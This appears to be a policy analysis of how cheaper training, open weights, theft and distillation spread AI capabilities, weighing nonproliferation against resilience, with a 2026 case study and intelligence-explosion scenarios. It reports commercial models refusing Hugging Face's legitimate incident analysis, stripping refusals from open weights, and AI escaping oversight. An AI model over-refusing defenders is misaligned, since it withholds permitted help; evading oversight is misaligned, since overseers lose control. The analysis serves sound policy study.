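The cost of getting the highest score on a benchmark rises even as the cost of getting any given score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that running a benchmark on whichever model held the record became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computation, the bill is ten times higher. In December 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle for its o3 model to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning.

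Better algorithms may not remove this cost entirely. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, Epoch AI's reply to Toby Ord, explains that harder tasks often need more steps. A model doing a week's work has to write more than a model answering a question, even if each word is cheap.

If the best models became too expensive for most people, dangerous capabilities would stay with rich companies and states for longer. So far, users with small budgets haven't fallen far behind. On the mathematics test, the best models that cost ten cents to run matched the scores one-dollar models had achieved about three months earlier. A limited budget made more difference on the science questions, where roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

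Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied the same question with a limit on cost. It estimated the longest task that a model had a 50% chance of completing for a small fraction of what a human would cost. With limits from a quarter down to a thirty-second of the human cost, the length of that task still doubled about every three months.

### The price of training a copy of GPT-4

A developer who wants to train a new model faces a different calculation. If better algorithms make training *r* times as efficient each year, a run that costs *C* today will cost *C* / *r*<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years. The time until it costs only *c* is therefore

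*t* = log(*C* / *c*) / log(*r*).

Training GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. Efficiency would have to improve a thousandfold to bring a $100 million run down to $100,000, which a small company or a well-funded criminal group could afford.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Years until the run costs $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 |

The rate of threefold a year is close to the best-known estimate for language models. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is 2.8-fold a year. Their 95 per cent interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. At those rates, the thousandfold improvement would take between about four and nearly twelve years. The rate of sixfold a year is slightly faster than the fastest rate in the interval.

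The 60-fold figure is much more speculative. It comes from the AI researcher Aaron Scher, who looked at models released between 2023 and 2025 to find the least computation anyone had needed to match an earlier level of capability. In a post on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, he estimated that this amount fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. At 16-fold, the cost of the run would take 2.5 years to fall to $100,000.

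Scher's rate may also be a poor guide to what a developer could do alone. Some efficient recent models learned partly from the outputs of larger ones, so their low training cost excludes what another company had spent on the larger models. An estimate that includes such models measures how cheaply followers can catch up with a leader, while the estimate by Ho and colleagues comes closer to measuring progress in training methods.

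Cheaper chips would shorten all these times. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years and algorithms improve threefold a year, the cost of the run would fall about 4.2-fold a year and reach $100,000 after 4.8 years. Kembery quoted a similar projection of a thousandfold fall in five years.

Developing a model costs more than its final training run, because the developer must pay for failed experiments, staff and data collection. Fogelson and colleagues also cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements save proportionally more in large training runs than in small ones, so a small developer may gain less each year than an average rate suggests. A rate measured over a decade may change, especially if AI systems take over much of the research.

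### Open-weight models

Few people who want a powerful model have to wait for training to get cheaper, because some companies publish the weights of their models, which users can download without paying for the training. Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have since published many of the strongest open-weight models.

A company that keeps a model on its own computers and sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, improve the model's safeguards, close a user's account or switch the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that the company loses these controls once it publishes the model's file. People can then copy the file, run it in secret, pass it on and retrain the model to remove its refusals. If the developer later discovers a dangerous capability, it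 cannot recall the copies.

The decision to publish therefore depends heavily on tests done beforehand, which can miss dangers. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2026 that such tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Open-weight models used to trail the best closed models by six months to a year, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Zhang cites. By May 2026, the gap had narrowed to about four months, according to Epoch AI. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated the gap at four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If the cost of training a given model falls to a third each year, someone with $100,000 would have to wait more than six years to train a model that costs $100 million today. If a company publishes an equivalent model,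 the same person may have it within months and can spend the money on running it.

Some AI models that anyone can download are too large for most people to run at home. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs about 500 gigabytes of fast memory, while the best gaming cards have about 32. A user without a large server can rent one, but the rental company may know who the user is.

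Smaller models avoid this obstacle. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on consumer hardware were a year or less behind the frontier. A person with a good gaming computer could therefore run a model roughly as capable as the best one from the year before, with no company monitoring its use. As Kembery argued, this makes large data centres less of a bottleneck.

These lags depend on a handful of companies with large budgets choosing to publish, and they would grow if those companies stopped. They are also measured mostly with benchmarks, and a model can match another on a benchmark without being as useful for difficult practical work.

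In August 2025 OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. According to Zhang, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biological work. Zhang also reported that the best models were within five points of a human expert's estimated score. Yet Hong and colleagues found no sign that leading models from about the same time helped novices complete the core laboratory tasks, so the ability to make a weapon may not spread as quickly as the models themselves.

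This kind of protection is weaker in cybersecurity, because the model can often do the work itself. If an open-weight model can find and exploit a flaw in a program, its user doesn't need manual skill or a laboratory. After such a capability appears at the frontier, defenders have a few months to look for the same flaws before an open-weight model with that capability is released, but they also have to get every hospital and power company to install the fixes.

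### Theft and imitation

A model can spread without its developer publishing it. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Meta lost control over access even though training the models hadn't become any cheaper.

LLaMA was weak by later standards, but the theft of a more dangerous program shows what could happen if a stronger model leaked. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Hackers published the tool that April, and after that no one could get the copies back. Other attackers were using it within weeks. Microsoft had released a patch in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

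A leading AI model would be more valuable to steal than most software, and Pilz and colleagues expect states, competitors and major terrorist groups to try. Cheaper training helps thieves only indirectly, because more companies then own powerful models. An attacker needs to break into only one of these companies, and a small company is unlikely to protect its computers as well as a large one.

Someone who can't steal a model can try to imitate it. In *distillation*, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 to make a chatbot called Alpaca this way. They used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples and trained the smallest version of LLaMA on them. In a first comparison, Alpaca behaved much like the OpenAI model. But later that year, researchers at the University of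 California, Berkeley, found that such imitations copied the original's style much better than its knowledge.

Alpaca was cheap partly because Meta had already paid to train LLaMA. Larger developers can build on other companies' models at a greater scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the accusation is right, competitors can use a company's best model to catch up even when the company refuses to publish it.

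Anthropic can close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, which makes large-scale imitation slower and more expensive. It can't prevent imitation completely while it sells access, because every customer needs to see the answers. Barring all outsiders from the model would prevent it, but the company would lose the income that pays for training the next one.

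## Restricting access or preparing for spread: proposals for cheap AI

Powerful AI models can reach new users within months through publication, theft or imitation, and cheaper training will eventually let many more groups build their own. Some writers want governments to control AI chips and models much as they control uranium. Others think controls can only delay this spread, and want governments to use the delay to prepare hospitals, power companies and laboratories for better-equipped attackers.

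### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for *nonproliferation*, a term from nuclear policy for keeping a capability from spreading to more actors. Dan Hendrycks runs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They aim this part of their plan at terrorists and other "rogue actors", and address rivalry between great powers separately. They think terrorists armed with AI could do unprecedented harm, so they want several lines of defence.

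*Compute security* means knowing where AI chips are and stopping people from smuggling them. In April 2026 the US Congress was considering the Chip Security Act. The bill would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

*Information security* means protecting a model's *weights* (its trained parameters) from theft. RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security standards, and found that such standards depend on a capable institution to run them, clear requirements, a way to check compliance and the power to enforce it.

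*AI safeguards* are technical measures that make a model less likely to help an attacker. A developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and can also run a second program that checks each request before the model answers.

If every attacker had to get past all three defences, and each defence independently stopped 80 per cent of attackers, only 0.8 per cent would succeed. But someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to steal it and can retrain it to stop refusing. That leaves only the control on chips, and a small enough model runs on a gaming card that nobody tracks. The plan therefore works only if developers everywhere, including in China, stop publishing the weights of models that could help with mass murder.

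Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, also wants several layers of control, because it expects people to get round any single one. It suggests limits on the computing power used for training, restrictions on what people can ask a model and how often, and identity checks for cloud customers. The last two apply only to models that a company runs as a service, and companies find it hard to police even those models. The Atlantic Council cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military. Competitors can also use a model's answers to build an imitation of it, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) questions whether technical barriers alone will stop them.

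### Toner's objection

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts most of the reasoning behind the plan. She agrees that advanced AI could make very harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that nobody can currently stop them reliably. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues against trying to prevent the spread of such models indefinitely.

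Her objection depends on the difference between the frontier and a fixed capability. A government that wants to watch the frontier can concentrate on the few largest computing clusters. To stop terrorists, it has to restrict a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of that capability keeps falling. Suppose it takes 100,000 AI chips at first, which few organisations own, and the number falls by two-thirds each year. Inspectors would need to find every cluster of about 33,000 chips after one year and about 400 after five. In less than nine years, they would need to find every cluster of eight chips, which a small business can buy.

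Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. They would come to resemble the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom describes, but without his assurance that it would work.

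She does not oppose delay. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*, when people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by postponing the release of open-weight models or by recognising sooner that a capability is coming. If open-weight models normally followed after six months, postponing their release by six months and predicting the capability six months before it reached the frontier would together triple the time for preparation.

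Toner suggests training the operators of power and water systems, building the best available models into defensive software, and planning for recovery after a large cyberattack. Against biological attacks, she proposes DNA screening, better vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and disease monitoring. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

How useful a buffer is depends on how long the defence takes. Six months may be enough to patch a web browser, but not to build a vaccine factory or replace the old computers in every hospital. A new technique might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer.

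Toner admits that very fast progress could defeat her strategy. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Her argument is about losing control over who has access to AI. She is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape their operators' control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. She thinks export controls on chips could still limit how many players can build frontier systems.

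### How long enforcement can keep up

In a RAND report, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) treats the problem as one of supply and demand. Actors try to acquire a capability when it is worth more to them than it costs. As the cost falls, more actors want the capability than the government will tolerate, so the government has more of them to restrain. Controls can therefore fail even if the government never relaxes them.

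In a purely illustrative example, a dangerous capability costs $100 million at first, and its cost falls to a tenth each year. Ten actors value it at more than $100 million, and each tenfold fall in cost multiplies the number who value it above its cost by ten. The government trusts the first ten and wants to stop everyone else. Restraining each of the others costs $1 million a year.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Actors who want it at that cost | Actors to restrain | Yearly cost of enforcement |
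|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 10 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $10 million | 100 | 90 | $90 million |
| 2 | $1 million | 1,000 | 990 | $990 million |
| 3 | $100,000 | 10,000 | 9,990 | $9.99 billion |

If *N* actors want the capability, the government tolerates *A* of them and restraining each of the rest costs *m*, then enforcement exceeds a budget of *B* when

(*N* − *A*) × *m* > *B*.

With a budget of $500 million, the controls in the example fail after about 1.7 years. An export control that doubled the cost of acquiring the capability would delay that failure by less than four months, because the cost falls so quickly. A cheaper enforcement method that cut *m* to a tenth of its value would delay it by about a year.

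Sytsma finds that a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Tools that make a technology more expensive to acquire delay failure for a limited period. Governments can extend that period by investing in enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Inspecting ten chip factories, for example, costs about the same whether their chips go to a thousand buyers or ten thousand.

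Raising the cost mostly affects actors for whom the capability is barely worth having. Doubling the cost of a $1 million capability would deter a fraudster who expects to make $1.1 million from it, but not a cult with $50 million that wants to end the world. But demand may be limited. If only 300 actors had any use for the capability, the government in the example could restrain 290 of them for $290 million a year, however cheap it became. The number of people who want to do harm therefore matters as much here as in Bostrom's argument.

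Sytsma wants governments to use the time they gain to control whatever else an attacker needs. A person with a perfect AI adviser still needs materials and equipment to make a pathogen, and these may stay scarce after the model is widely available. DNA screening, for example, restricts access to synthetic DNA rather than to AI models, so it would remain useful even if every attempt to contain the models had failed.

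Controls can also drive people away from monitored services. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models how users choose between governed and ungoverned ways of getting AI when policy changes their relative costs. In its model, a policy can accomplish little or even make proliferation worse. If a firm could use a monitored service for $10,000 a year or run an open-weight model itself for $12,000, a rule that added $3,000 of checks to the service would make the open-weight model cheaper. The firm would have much the same capability as before, but nobody could monitor how the firm used it.

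### AI-assisted hacking in 2026

In 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for about nine months, partly because it feared people would use it to produce disinformation. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. This was something like an adaptation buffer for computer security, intended to let those organisations find and fix flaws in important software before others had such a model.

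People credited the Mythos models with finding thousands of unknown software flaws, some of them decades old. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in an interview that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and was especially good at writing programs that exploit them (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). But in some tests it was only a little better than its competitors, and he thought the tests weren't very good. He and other security specialists wrote to the US government that such models were "not uniquely good" at this work. If so, keeping Mythos private gave defenders a shorter head start than its reputation implied.

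On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, built from the same base model as Mythos 5. It had retrained Fable to refuse requests for attacks and added a separate program to block malicious requests. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't identify users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that officials cited national security, and that the dispute concerned a possible way to bypass the model's safeguards.

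According to Lawfare, the order was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips. International rules on such controls gave little guidance because, as SIPRI has explained, how they apply to AI models is open to interpretation. The Atlantic Council reports that the government soon reversed the order and went back to letting companies decide which customers were safe.

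The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory promoted its model as carrying no risk of export controls. Training a large model takes longer than a day, so the American order can't have caused Z.ai to build GLM-5.2. But the order gave foreign companies a good reason to use models that Washington couldn't switch off, a kind of backfiring that RAND's model allows for.

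The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag of open-weight models on hacking tasks at six to ten months in its 2025 tests, but at only four to seven months in July 2026. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that part of the evidence comes from only a handful of *cyber ranges*, simulated networks for practising attacks and defence.

AISI also estimated the cost of using 100 million tokens on a cyber range. At advertised prices, it was about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. But these prices are for the same number of tokens, and an attempt with a cheaper model may be less likely to succeed. They also leave out the attacker's own work and the difficulty of getting into a real network.

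If the lag stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This projection from earlier models could be wrong if Mythos was an unusually large advance, but it was still a sensible basis for defenders' deadlines.

Defenders used some of the time well. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) reports that two security firms used AI to find flaws in PHP, software behind an estimated 70 per cent of the world's websites. On 14 July, about three months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them by urgency and passes them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. By then, between two-fifths and three-quarters of the expected buffer had passed. The announcement said that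 Gold Eagle had begun collecting and ranking reports, but gave no figures on how quickly anyone was fixing the flaws. Without such figures, it's impossible to tell how much safer the delay made the public.

Governments may also want the time to get ahead of other countries. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* urges Washington to turn new discoveries into security capabilities before they reach its rivals. These could include better defences, but when an intelligence agency keeps a software flaw secret for its own use, everyone's computers stay exposed to it. WannaCry spread using a tool stolen from an agency that had done this.

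A long buffer is expensive for developers. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), explains that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. If a model would earn a steady income for six months before competitors caught up, delaying its release by two months without slowing them would cost its developer a third of that income. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep buffers short unless governments pay them or impose the same delay on everyone.

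Small organisations may also struggle to afford the tools they need during the buffer. The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks defenders competing with attackers need the best AI available, which keeps getting more expensive. A hospital that can afford only last year's model would then have the same tools as the criminals attacking it.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey models the decision to publish or withhold an AI system that can help both attackers and defenders. Withholding it delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the weights, imitate the system or use a foreign equivalent, but the volunteers who maintain a small piece of software often can't.

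In the model, each group has a rate, λ, at which it finds a substitute. The average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having found a substitute after *t* years is

1 − *e*<sup>−λ*t*</sup>.

In Commey's illustrative figures, 95% of sophisticated attackers and 70% of defenders with few resources would get access to a system within a year even if it were withheld. Almost no opportunistic attackers would, because they would use the system only if it were easy to get. Publishing the system gives everyone access at once, so the effect of withholding it for a year is the share of each group that would still be without it.

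| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one within a year | Chance of still being without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders with few resources | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | About 0% | About 100% |

At these rates, withholding a model delays opportunistic attackers the most and sophisticated attackers the least. Withholding therefore makes more sense for biology than for espionage. Amodei's main fear is a disturbed loner who could never make a pathogen without help, and withholding a model might stop that person. A foreign intelligence service that already has an equivalent loses little when a company withholds its model, while its targets may lose a useful defence.

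The response to the July attack on Hugging Face shows how safeguards on AI models can obstruct defenders. The company's security team tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the evidence of an attack as an attempt to carry one out. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies. Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted open-weight model ready for emergencies. A single incident is weak evidence of how often safeguards obstruct defenders or how much harm the delay usually does.

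Commey also considers giving selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, somewhat as Project Glasswing did with access alone. This gives them a head start only if they install their defences before publication and before the attackers find a substitute. If defenders finish at a rate of μ, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and publication comes after τ years, the probability of success is

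μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>).

With Commey's illustrative value of 2.5 for μ, defenders take about five months on average. The next table compares them with defenders who take two years, using AISI's estimates of the lag as the window lengths. The attackers' rate is 0.95 throughout.

| Average time to install defences | Success with a 4-month window | Success with a 7-month window |
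|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 50% | 63% |
| 2 years | 13% | 20% |

Slow defenders gain much less from three more months of secrecy than from installing patches faster. A large software company with an automatic update system may benefit a lot from early access, while a rural hospital or water company may get almost nothing from it. Commey therefore wants developers to tie early access to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, not only to a date.

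Under the model, safeguards can also be worth including even when an expert can remove them, because opportunistic users may not bother or know how. But the same safeguards will sometimes hinder legitimate work, as they did at Hugging Face.

Commey compared permanent control, early access for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Under his basic assumptions, early access did slightly better than open weights with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6 per cent, early access in 31.3 per cent, permanent control in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent.

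These percentages depend on the range of assumptions he chose to test, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Permanent control was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with a narrower range and in 32.3 per cent with a wider one. Nobody has measured how quickly real attackers find substitutes, how long different defenders take to install protection, or how many people attack only because a model is easy to get. The size of a catastrophe is also an assumption. If publishing a model creates even a small chance of an irreversible disaster, the policy that is best on ordinary assumptions may be a terrible choice.

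### Resilience without extraordinary powers

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They are responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable capabilities justify "extraordinary" restrictions on what companies can release.

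They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for it, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. The June order against Anthropic did all three. It was a precaution against possible misuse, it cut off customers whom nobody had accused of anything, and it came in a letter from one cabinet member. They consider export controls on chips more modest.

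Kapoor and Narayanan fear that governments serious about nonproliferation would have to keep expanding their powers. After restricting chips, they would need to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the publication of research or the movement of researchers. The nuclear regime took decades of diplomacy and some military force, even though governments could build it around controlling enriched uranium. AI has no comparable material, and governments might have to repeat the process for the next powerful digital technology.

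Opponents of restricting access point to the US government's attempts to control encryption software in the 1990s. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their messages, so they imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because encryption made police work harder but could not be used to start an epidemic.

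Software that automatically finds flaws in programs is a closer comparison. These tools have long searched programs on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan think society can absorb AI in the same way if it prepares. They consider Project Glasswing important but not enough, and propose using AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying people who report flaws in a wide range of systems outside technology companies.

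They also admit that earlier transitions were painful. They note that teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines before defences improved, and think government action might have reduced the damage. People could learn from those attacks because the sites recovered, but an engineered epidemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Their case is therefore much stronger for ordinary cybercrime than for the worst biological attacks.

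In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These measures also restrict access, and Sytsma recommends similar ones. The two sides agree more than the labels "nonproliferation" and "resilience" suggest. They mainly disagree about whether to restrict the AI models too, and for how long.

Supporters of resilience acknowledge that it is politically harder to achieve than restriction. A president can restrict a handful of companies with one order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and water systems requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. The US government has often been bad at this. Kapoor and Narayanan respond that restrictions are brittle, because one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat them and leave an unprepared society exposed. That is a good reason to start on resilience early, but it doesn't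 rule out restricting models in the meantime.

### Losses that governments can't reverse

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. He argues that waiting may permanently remove some choices. His argument covers the danger that AI systems might escape human control, as well as the danger of terrorists with cheap tools.

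The regime he has in mind would ban training runs that use more than a certain amount of computation. Governments would move large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and let other countries inspect the results. They would also restrict research that made dangerous models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models that weren't catastrophically dangerous.

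Stopping a dangerous model from being trained is much easier than containing it afterwards. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even a government that deleted all its copies might be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He considers four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can find them. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods, since knowledge of those methods can't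 be erased.

Better algorithms would also make the regime harder to enforce. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today, two years of threefold yearly gains in efficiency would reduce that to about 11,000, which inspectors could still hope to find. At 60-fold a year, the highest estimate Barnett cites, the number would fall to about 28, and a monitoring system built for large data centres would be useless. Barnett therefore thinks a pause of more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research, and he suggests governments might track researchers and interview them about their work.

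Nobody can predict when the point of no return will come, so he recommends acting early to keep the option open. The expected value of acting early is the chance that governments will need the option multiplied by the harm it would then prevent. A 2 per cent chance of preventing $5 trillion of damage would be worth up to $100 billion, and tracking large clusters of chips might well cost less.

Using the option would be far more intrusive than preserving it. A register of large data centres is a modest measure by Kapoor and Narayanan's standards, but questioning scientists about forbidden ideas is an extraordinary one. Some powers are also hard to take back from a government, which is why Sanchez objected to leaving unused cameras in people's homes. Irreversibility is therefore a reason for caution about surveillance as well as dangerous models.

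Barnett's reply is most persuasive about frontier AI, where Toner also thinks some controls could work. It is a weaker defense of permanent nonproliferation, because he agrees with her that cheaper training undermines limits on computing power. Governments could track the largest computing clusters and still assume that criminals will eventually have the kind of AI those clusters produce today.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, favour a similar combination. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but build the expertise to regulate well if it becomes necessary. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, look for measures that would be cheap or useful even if the worst risks never materialised. They recommend investing more in resilience and in technology that would let rival states verify an AI agreement without trusting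 each other. They also want to avoid a regulatory system that officials or a few large companies could easily abuse. A verification system that reveals only the size of a training run would be harder to abuse than one that shows inspectors everything a data centre is doing, but researchers still have to show that it can withstand a government determined to cheat.

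## What the Singularity thesis adds to each side

Most proposals for dealing with cheap AI assume people will have time to carry them out. A hospital may need years to replace its old computers, and a legislature as long to pass a law. If AI systems designed better AI systems, and each improvement sped up the next, governments might have only months to respond.

### A century of inventions in a decade

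In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would happen if AI compressed a hundred years of technological progress into ten. To show how this might feel, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster, starting in 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. People's thinking and institutions don't speed up, so it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

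They think this acceleration is likely because AI research effort could grow much faster than human research effort, which rises by about 4 per cent a year. They estimated that the hardware available to run AI was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the amount needed to run a model of a given ability was falling to a tenth of its previous level each year. Developers could therefore run 25 times as many copies of such a model every year.

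In their model, making a century's progress in a decade requires at least a 600-fold increase in total research effort. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario gives a ten-million-fold increase, a thousand times more than the higher requirement. But the calculation applies only once AI can do nearly all the thinking that human researchers do, which they expect within two decades.

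An acceleration like this would bring many destructive inventions close together. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention engineered pathogens, armed drones the size of insects, much larger nuclear arsenals and the molecular assemblers that worried Joy. If a new technology for mass killing appeared every ten years and each defence took five years to build, people would be exposed about half the time. If one appeared every year and each defence still took five years, people would always face five undefended threats at once.

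Governments might also learn of the threats too late. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that official testers see models only shortly before release, so a developer could have a dangerous capability internally without the government knowing. They also worry about theft. A stolen AI system might improve itself, which the tool behind the WannaCry attack didn't do after hackers published it. Clymer and colleagues call rapid self-improvement speculative, and their definition of it allows for almost a hundred times the computation that frontier developers use for training. If a thief needed anything close to that much, a few gaming cards couldn't supply it.

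An intelligence explosion would also make it harder to control the AI systems themselves. Developers have relied on people to spot bad behaviour during training and correct it. That works less well once a system does things its overseers can't understand, and it could fail badly if the system then designs its own successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* accepts that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

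### Cheaper research, goods and defences

The same acceleration would give optimists much of what they hope for. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's progress to more than double average incomes, and robots that build more robots could raise them much further. Factory output might double every few years or even months. Energy need not run short soon, since people use energy equal to only about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

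Defences would get cheaper too. If AI cut the time needed to build a defence from five years to six months, people facing a new threat every year would again be exposed only half the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that richer societies tend to spend more on safety. But some defences would still take longer to develop, because researchers can't rush every human drug trial.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, writes for readers who want faster growth. He defines the Singularity as economic growth so rapid that standard economics starts to fail. Even he thinks the bottlenecks are as real as the evidence that AI is beginning to improve itself.

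AI could also improve very fast without making most goods cheaper. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, mainly in fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is also easy to check whether an attack on a program works, so hacking might improve years before anyone learns to build houses or vaccine factories much faster.

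### When the leader pulls away

If capability grows exponentially, a developer that stays two months ahead keeps the same proportional advantage, about 15 per cent if capability doubles every ten months. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead becomes proportionally larger, even if all developers follow the same growth path.

The equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>2</sup>, Ord's simplest example of an explosion, shows how quickly this can happen. In the table, the follower starts with a capability of 1 and reaches 2 after ten months.

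| Month | Follower | Leader, two months ahead | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 16 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 17.5 | 8 | 40 | 5 |

The follower still reaches every level two months after the leader. If a capability of 5 were enough to design a lethal virus, the leader could design one in month 14 and the follower in month 16. An explosion therefore doesn't stop a dangerous capability from spreading unless the leader uses its advantage to hold the others back. It might buy up scarce chips and sites for power stations, influence the rules in its favour or, if it were a state, use force.

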